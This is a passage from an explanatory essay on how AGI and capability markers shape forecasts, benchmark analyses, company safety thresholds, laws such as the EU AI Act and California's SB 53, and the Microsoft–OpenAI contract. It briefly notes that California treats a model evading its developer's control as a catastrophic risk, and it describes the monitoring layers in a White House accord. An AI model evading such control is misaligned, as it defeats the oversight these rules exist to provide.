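Krakauer tested this by comparing the scores of 19 AI models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This total accounted for 90% of the variation.

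He argues that the general factor has since weakened because companies have begun to specialise. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those released from April to September 2024.

The evidence for that decline is weak, partly because each period contains only seven models. His abstract also reports a fall to 64% on a set of four tests after September 2024, but that figure comes from four models, too few for his significance test. Where he could apply the significance test, it never confirmed a second factor.

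Higher scores could also make the general factor appear weaker, even without any specialisation. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, they differ less, and chance accounts for more of the remaining difference.

Krakauer also concludes that AI models trade one strength for another. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining scores on different tests had an average correlation of −0.24. But arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. The five tests count almost equally towards the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With $K$ tests whose remaining scores vary equally, the average correlation has to be

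$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five tests, that is −0.25, so his figure is about what we would expect even without any trade-off between abilities. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more interesting, because the calculation doesn't force them to be. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. These could be real groups of abilities, though 19 models are too few for us to be confident.

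#### Larger studies

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 to analyse 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests. One component accounted for 79% of the variation, and the standard checks supported only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. The two results aren't independent, because both studies took their scores from the same organisation, Artificial Analysis.

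Much of this pattern may reflect newer models being better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true fall could be zero.

Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on each test from their scores on the others. For four tests of professional or multi-step work, a single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with another family of methods. A single average therefore explains most of the variation, and it is unclear how much more several factors would add.

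In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models from a different leaderboard. They found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each test predicted unseen results somewhat better than a general factor alone. Larger models weren't better at everything, since progress on one test could go with worse results on another.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put AI models on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but they accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They cite an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often have that mix.

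Together, these studies make a general factor fairly likely, at least for the tests that researchers commonly run, which may be more alike than real jobs are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many of these tests measure the same thing. Tests that leave out long-term memory can't show whether it improves along with other abilities.

#### Why a general factor isn't enough

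Even a general factor that explained all the differences between models wouldn't make AI less jagged, because jaggedness is the unevenness of a single model's abilities. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one number is enough to rank the models, but all three are still terrible at reading clocks.

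The pattern also depends on how companies have trained models so far. Someone could train a model specifically for cyber attacks, and its general score might hardly change. A general factor is useful for comparing ordinary models, but a low score is only weak evidence that an unusual model is safe.

### Profiles instead of levels

Scales can meet many of these objections if results are published as a profile, with a separate result for each ability. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list a model's mixture of levels in its documentation. Burnell and colleagues would report ten percentiles and no overall level. A profile would reveal a model that is exceptional at hacking but ordinary at everything else, if someone had tested its hacking.

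A profile of abilities doesn't show how a system will tend to behave. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of its tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it follows human values. They also say anyone deploying a system should try it on the actual work from start to finish, because tests of mental abilities can't replace that. Autonomy can also have a profile. *Defining AI Agents* separates a system's ability to work without guidance from how it interacts with its surroundings, how it learns, how it pursues goals, and how consistent it stays over time.

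The main drawback of a profile is that officials still have to decide which results matter and how high is too high. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives an example of a rule that would require quarterly assessments and transparency reports when a system's weighted ability score is above 60% and a measure of its stability is above 0.75. The figures are templates, not proposed final cutoffs.

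Requiring both conditions makes sense for deciding whether a system is reliably general, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether one is dangerous. A system that could design a pathogen on only some of its attempts might fail the stability test and so not get the extra monitoring. For dangerous abilities, a high result on one test should be enough to trigger that monitoring.

### Which decisions need a scale and which need a point

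A scale suits decisions about amounts, such as how many inspectors a regulator should hire or how long it should test a model. A labour ministry can use a profile to decide which workers need retraining first. These decisions don't require anyone to say whether AGI has arrived, and a small error in the score leads only to a small error in the response.

Yes-or-no decisions need a threshold. A court has to decide whether the driver or the company is responsible for a crash, and an AI developer has to decide whether to release a model. Staged release makes the release decision more gradual, but someone still has to decide when each group gets access.

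The law commissions' approach to cars is a good guide to choosing a threshold. They set theirs where a driver could safely stop watching the road, because responsibility depended on that. For a model that might help with cyber attacks, the threshold would similarly be the point where it could do serious damage despite the safeguards in place. That depends much more on its cyber skills and how much freedom people give it than on its general level.

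A scale for the ability a threshold covers is still useful for predicting when models will reach that threshold. Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 80 on a cyber test, and the best score has risen from 20 to 50 in the past year. If the pace holds, developers have about a year to get the safeguards ready.

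## How the choice of marker changes a forecast

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers two questions that seem to be about nearly the same event. In the latest survey, one produced a forecast of 2042 and the other 2098. Other forecasts from 2026 predict that their markers will be reached as early as 2028. Part of that spread is disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

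### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these researchers, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A question about the full automation of labour, which 774 answered, set the threshold at the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

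Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation, 69 years later.

The order of the two forecasts is also odd. If a job is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. It could even come earlier, because a machine might do a whole job better than a worker while being worse at one part of it.

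AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the sample, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives the dates.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
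| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap in years between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have come closer. Full automation is still forecast to be about four times as far away as HLMI. Counting from the year of each survey, the ratio was 3.7 in 2022, 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024.

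The newest figures are also based on answers researchers gave before GPT-5 and the 2026 models came out. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds participants.

#### Why the answers differ so much

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) rules out curve fitting as the explanation, because it shows that the gap is also present in the raw answers. Among people asked to name a year, the median respondent gave HLMI even odds within 20 years and full automation even odds within 70. Among people asked for a probability, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance and full automation a 2% chance within 20 years.

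Only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. In the group that gave probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for full automation. To explain the whole gap, researchers would have to expect about a 65% chance of a catastrophe or crackdown big enough to prevent the milestone from being reached in that time.

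The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possibilities. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may give dates for the adoption of AI despite the instruction not to. The first is doubtful because respondents don't seem to have been thinking mainly of physical work. When they named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91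 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

The second is easier to believe, because Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake. They describe the full automation forecast as requiring "economic deployment", which respondents were told to ignore. A researcher halfway through a long survey could easily misread the question too.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking some people about full automation without the list of jobs, and others about HLMI after showing them the list. If the list moved the forecast date for HLMI by decades, the gap would reflect how people answer surveys more than any difference between tasks and occupations.

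#### The same marker, asked in two ways

The form of the question also changes the forecast, even when the marker stays the same. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, while the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore averages two estimates that differ by a factor of two.

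Adamczewski also favors combining the HLMI and full automation answers. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that the HLMI result had received far more coverage than the full automation result, and a combined figure would stop people from quoting whichever result they preferred.

It isn't clear which event the 2073 forecast refers to. If half of the respondents misread a question, averaging their answers with everyone else's doesn't correct the mistake. Some of the change also comes from his use of medians instead of means, a choice he says he has very low confidence in. His advice to show the range of opinion is easier to accept. He found that one large group of researchers thought full automation by 2080 or 2100 was almost impossible, while another thought it was almost certain. A date of 2116 doesn't represent the views of either group.

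#### Thirteen years of apparent stability

Comparing surveys with different definitions can hide a real change of opinion or suggest one that didn't happen. Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a median estimate of even odds for HLMI around 2040 to 2050. The 2024 survey's estimate of 2042 falls in the same range, so a chart of the two would make it look as if expert opinion had hardly changed.

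But Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI is easier to reach. If researchers now expect the harder milestone at about the time they once expected the easier one, they expect considerably faster AI progress than they used to.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and get scored on them, has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and for the first general AI. The weak version requires a single system that can:

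- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- get at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The stronger version requires a two-hour Turing test that can include images and sound, a robot that assembles a model car from the instructions, and high scores on MMLU and a set of programming problems. Today's best models would probably meet the MMLU and programming requirements, so most of the extra time is presumably for the robot and the harder Turing test.

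*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that around February 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI. By late July, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The forecast for the easier milestone had moved six months later, while the forecast for the harder one had moved nine months earlier. Anyone who followed only one question and assumed the other had moved the same way would have been wrong.

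The Forecasting Research Institute set a different standard for its panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

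The experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but these figures assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying them by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. A headline that says experts expect AGI by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early.

Definitions can't account for the whole gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the panel's 2050, because different people answered. AI Impacts respondents dated HLMI eight years earlier than the panel dated AGI, even though HLMI is harder than the panel's AGI in most respects. HLMI covers physical work and must be cheaper than people. The panel must therefore be more sceptical or be reading the question more strictly.

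The same panel's other answers are better evidence of how the choice of marker changes a forecast. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. In a single survey, the panel's experts therefore put two measures of very capable AI twenty years apart.

### Short forecasts are the most sensitive

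Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that definitions matter more the sooner someone expects powerful AI. If someone expects it within a few years, she says, changing the definition can easily double or triple that time.

She guesses that AI research will reach adequacy, when machines can just about keep it going alone, within the next couple of years. She expects parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year of that. If "a couple" means two, these dates are two, four and five years away. She could therefore truthfully say that automated AI research is two years away or five, depending on which marker the listener had in mind.

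She expects the last step to be quick because AI companies at parity would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Her other three milestones apply the same tests to AI production, which includes making chips and generating power. She gives less precise timing for these, though adequacy in production is similar to the self-sufficient AI population she thinks will probably exist within ten years.

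In Cotra's forecast, three years separate a laboratory that still depends on its staff from one where they hinder the work. A difference of that size would hardly matter to someone who expected AGI in 2060.

Cotra's dates may already be outdated. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying in the autumn that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She said "naively" because she was describing where a trend pointed, rather than giving a new median forecast. Superintelligence is also a much higher bar than research adequacy.

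### Trends without an obvious finishing line

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by predicting a continuous measure. The two best known are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

#### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

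$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

A horizon of three hours doesn't mean that the AI works for three hours. Nor does it mean that the AI can do any three-hour job, since the test tasks have clear instructions and checkable results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government database of occupations. They found that models in mid-2024 succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that took people an hour and a half. By METR's measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading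 model released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of only an hour. Both results can be right, because the tasks and the standards of success were different.

METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When a model can do nearly every task in the set, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. METR can add longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow.

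#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem for longer by combining many tests. Epoch AI uses the pattern of scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability, roughly as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. It can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy.

The scores on a graded scale have no meaning by themselves. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. According to Epoch's figures from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had 167 points, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, the best score would reach 180 in the summer of 2027 and 200 around the start of 2029. But no score marks the point where AI can run a company or replace a programmer, so those dates aren't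 yet forecasts of anything that people outside AI care about.

The index is still useful for forecasts about pace. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that progress on a similar measure will be a decent amount faster in 2026 than in 2025. People can check that prediction without agreeing on what AGI means.

#### Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a level. If the time horizon is now $H_0$, doubles every $d$ months and needs to reach $H$, the wait in months is

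$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. Counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000, a steady trend from there gives these dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | October 2027 | April 2028 | March 2029 |
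| One working year | September 2028 | June 2029 | January 2031 |
| Three working years | January 2029 | December 2029 | October 2031 |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, raising the threshold from month-long to year-long tasks makes the forecast date 14 months later. Requiring a higher success rate also delays it. Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success was more than five times its horizon at 80%, so at the same pace, requiring 80% instead of 50% adds at least nine months for any given task length.

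The panel's experts did not expect AI to reach the eight-hour mark until 2030, much later than METR's trend implies. Going from about three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which is less than six months at the four-month pace and about eight months at the six-month pace. Many of the experts may have answered before METR published the Mythos result, when the record was only an hour and a half, but even from there the four-month trend reaches eight hours in early 2027. They either expected progress to slow sharply or gave METR's trend little weight.

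#### Kokotajlo's automated coder

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the time horizon to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Cotra's terms, this is roughly parity for one kind of work in one company.

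In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved partly because of new data, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

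Dividing the requirement by three removes $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, doublings. At four months per doubling, that makes the date a little over six months earlier, which is about a third of his whole revision. That part of the revision required no change in METR's data.

The change may well have been right, because if a model with a modest measured horizon turns out to be very useful to engineers, a smaller horizon may be enough to replace them. But it was a judgement about what measured horizons mean in practice, and critics could reasonably make a different one. Kokotajlo's median also depends on progress speeding up, since a horizon that doubles steadily every four months reaches one year only in mid-2029.

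By November he sounded more alarmed. Mother Jones quotes him as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is yet another marker, but an automated coder would normally come before it, so he presumably now expects one before mid-2028.

Mertens and colleagues' forecast also has a threshold, though a less obvious one. They project that, if recent trends continue, AI will do most text-based tasks by 2030 with a success rate of 88% to 97%, where success means work of "minimally sufficient quality". An employer who needs good work would have to wait longer, and couldn't tell from the headline figure how much longer.

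### Which forecasts can anyone settle?

The AI Impacts milestones suit a survey, which only has to record opinions, but they would be hard to bet on because nobody can test every human task to show that HLMI has arrived. Cotra's milestones and the automated coder are also hard to check, because no company is likely to remove its people or its AIs just to settle a forecast.

A vaguer definition leaves even experts disagreeing about the present. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample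 is small, but the respondents were applying the same definition to the same models. If two sides can't agree on whether a system already meets that definition, waiting won't settle a bet on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves yes if more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists. A vote always produces an answer, but it means panellists are forecasting when the panel will agree that AGI exists rather than when AGI will arrive. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will be slow to agree should give a later date.

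That distinction has already caused confusion. Another of the panel's questions described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say that each came closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a probability. The institute changed the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A predicted share of the panel is very different from a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

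Questions about METR's horizons and Epoch AI's scores are easier to settle, since someone only has to look up a published number. A question about an eight-hour horizon at 80% success is about as clear as forecasting questions get. But these questions can be settled only while the measure still works. A working year is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so METR couldn't use anything like its present tasks to confirm that an AI had reached Kokotajlo's required horizon.

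Metaculus's questions are also precise, but precise rules can misclassify a system. Its weak question requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT papers in training. This was a sensible way to stop a model from memorising the answers, but a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than that. A strict judge could reject a system for having seen too many SAT papers, even if it does original mathematics. A developer could also build a system that passed all four tests, including the video game, but was of little use for anything else.

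Narrowing a question usually removes whatever was hardest to measure. For AI, that tends to be the ability to handle long, untidy work whose results nobody can easily check. The eight-hour question leaves this out almost entirely, while the panel's AGI question includes it but needs a vote to settle the answer. A forecaster could ask both and add a third: if AI succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, how likely is the panel to declare AGI by 2035? Comparing that forecast with one made without the condition would show how informative the forecaster thinks the eight-hour mark is about AGI. If the two forecasts barely differed, passing the mark would be a poor reason to change plans.

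## Which markers laws, contracts and company policies use

The main AI rules of 2026 use markers other than AGI. The leading companies' safety policies call for safeguards when a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and the main laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. The best-known contract with an AGI clause lost that clause in April.

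### Dangerous abilities in company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets capability thresholds in a few risky fields and links them to safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them, all without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

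A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company had used it.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level in September, while people were still arguing over whether it was AGI. Nobody had to settle that argument before deciding how to guard the model, as they would have under a rule triggered by AGI.

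Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people who have only basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. Claude Opus 5.5 is at CB-1 but not CB-2. A biosecurity official could not have learned either fact from a verdict on whether Opus 5.5 was AGI.

A weapons threshold of this kind compares a person who has AI with the same person without it, instead of comparing AI with people. Researchers call the difference uplift. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure by themselves and 20% can with a chatbot's advice. The chatbot can't physically carry out the procedure, so it is far below human level at it, but its advice makes novices ten times as likely to succeed. Google DeepMind's policy also uses uplift for cyber attacks, with a threshold based on how much expected harm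 the model's help would add.

OpenAI's Critical level is closer to what Ajeya Cotra calls adequacy, because it covers attacks that need no people. Whether a model reaches it also depends on the targets. If companies used AI to repair their software, the same model might no longer be able to break into many well-defended systems. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new capabilities by whether they change the existing risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders. The dependence on targets is useful for this, because a threshold that ignored defence would cover only the attackers' side of that balance.

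The weakness of company thresholds is that companies apply them to their own models. Words such as "significant" and "many" leave room for judgement, and the company making that judgement also wrote the threshold, may revise it, and loses sales if the model fails. Aguilera Briones treats company thresholds as operating rules rather than definitions of AGI, and argues that research on risky behaviour can proceed without the AGI label. But it still matters who writes these rules and who certifies the results. An outside evaluator with full access would address some of these concerns, although the company would still control the threshold.

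Some markers concern research rather than weapons. Anthropic watches for AI doubling the speed of its own progress, and Congress may take up something similar. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has been reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build new models with little human involvement. What the requirements cover would depend on how "little" is defined. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, but a person supervised all of it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this was already recursive self-improvement.

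### Generality in European law

The EU AI Act comes closer than most laws to using generality as a trigger. It places duties on companies that offer a general-purpose AI model, which it defines as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't list the tasks or say how many make a wide range, which could have led to long court disputes over the same questions that divide researchers about the word "most".

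The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 classify AI models largely by training compute and type of output rather than by capability thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria still doesn't count if it does only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines' example is a model trained only to transcribe speech.

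For an ordinary model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on each token of training text, the computing needed is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The table gives invented models that would land almost exactly on the thresholds in force:

| Operations in training | What the threshold is for | Parameters | Tokens |
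|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | General-purpose model, EU | 10 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| $10^{25}$ | Presumed systemic risk, EU | 100 billion | 17 trillion |
| $10^{26}$ | Frontier model, California | 1 trillion | 17 trillion |

The EU's definition of generality is therefore far less demanding than the usual definitions of AGI. The 2023 chatbots that Morris and colleagues rated only "Emerging" would easily have qualified as general under it. A low threshold makes sense for the duties involved, which include documenting the model and giving other businesses the information they need to build on it safely. A business that builds a recruitment tool on a chatbot needs that information whether or not the chatbot can match a skilled adult at most tasks.

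Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The legal standard is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the standard compares models with other AI, it rises as the leading models improve and doesn't require a definition of a typical human. The Act presumes that a model meets the standard if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below this threshold.

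#### Why lawmakers count operations

A company can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. The figure is also hard to dispute and doesn't depend on which test a company chooses. However, it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities.

Better algorithms make this fault worse each year. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three annually, an ability that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Small models trained to imitate larger ones could fall below it sooner. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover many models that were no longer close to the frontier. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better remedy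 for the few that turn out to be dangerous.

### Computing power and revenue in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is largely similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

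The law uses revenue to identify companies that can afford a compliance department, so that it doesn't overburden university laboratories and start-ups. Because revenue doesn't measure a model's capability, a small company with a very dangerous model could face fewer duties than a large company with a safer one. That gap is tolerable as long as few small companies can afford to train models at this scale.

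The California law lets large developers decide which abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must explain in their own frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for those abilities. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

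This lets the thresholds change as researchers learn more, without a new statute each time. But it also gives legal force to definitions written by private companies. Aguilera Briones calls a society's capacity to contest, certify and revise the categories it adopts from others "definitional sovereignty". California has only part of this capacity. It can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but the developer still decides where the threshold lies.

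Federal law could override state laws, but the new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only those less strict than the federal one. A state could therefore keep a lower threshold or a shorter reporting deadline.

### The contract that depended on AGI

A clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology wouldn't extend to AGI. OpenAI used its charter's definition of AGI, and its own board was to decide when the company had met it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could therefore have lost its rights to new technology because of how the board interpreted the phrase "most economically valuable work".

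Later documents contained a financial test. Willison's history of the clause describes reporting that AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. Profit doesn't measure intelligence, though it seems more objective than a judgement about intelligence. A popular chatbot that carried advertising might earn $100 billion while failing at most jobs, and a true AGI might earn little if competitors offered the same thing for less. The test also depended on what the systems could earn, so somebody would still have had to forecast their profits and defend the forecast.

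Under the October 2025 terms, which added the expert panel, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. These limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The two companies also chose computing power when they needed a threshold that engineers could check routinely.

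The April 2026 amendment to Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement replaced AGI with dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, regardless of technological progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, and PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* reports that these also don't depend on technological progress. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel to declare AGI and OpenAI has no duty to announce it.

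So under this contract, nobody now decides whether AGI has arrived. If the clause had still been in force in September, Greg Brockman's remark about having reached AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

The Decoder reports that the immediate cause of the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their existing contract. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both said publicly that they wanted more flexibility and certainty. The difficulty of defining AGI is therefore not the whole reason the companies stopped using it as a marker. Still, two well-advised companies with a great deal at stake tried a board's decision, a profit test and an expert panel before settling on fixed dates.

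### "Super intelligence" in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. From the title alone, one might think the signatories had agreed what to do when such a system appeared.

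They had agreed on something more ordinary. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cyber security, biology and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others

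The accord calls on every company "training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the four layers of checks. The checks therefore apply now to any company at the frontier, whatever level its models have reached. Neither Arnold & Porter nor Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports a definition of super intelligence in the accord, and the four layers don't seem to need one.

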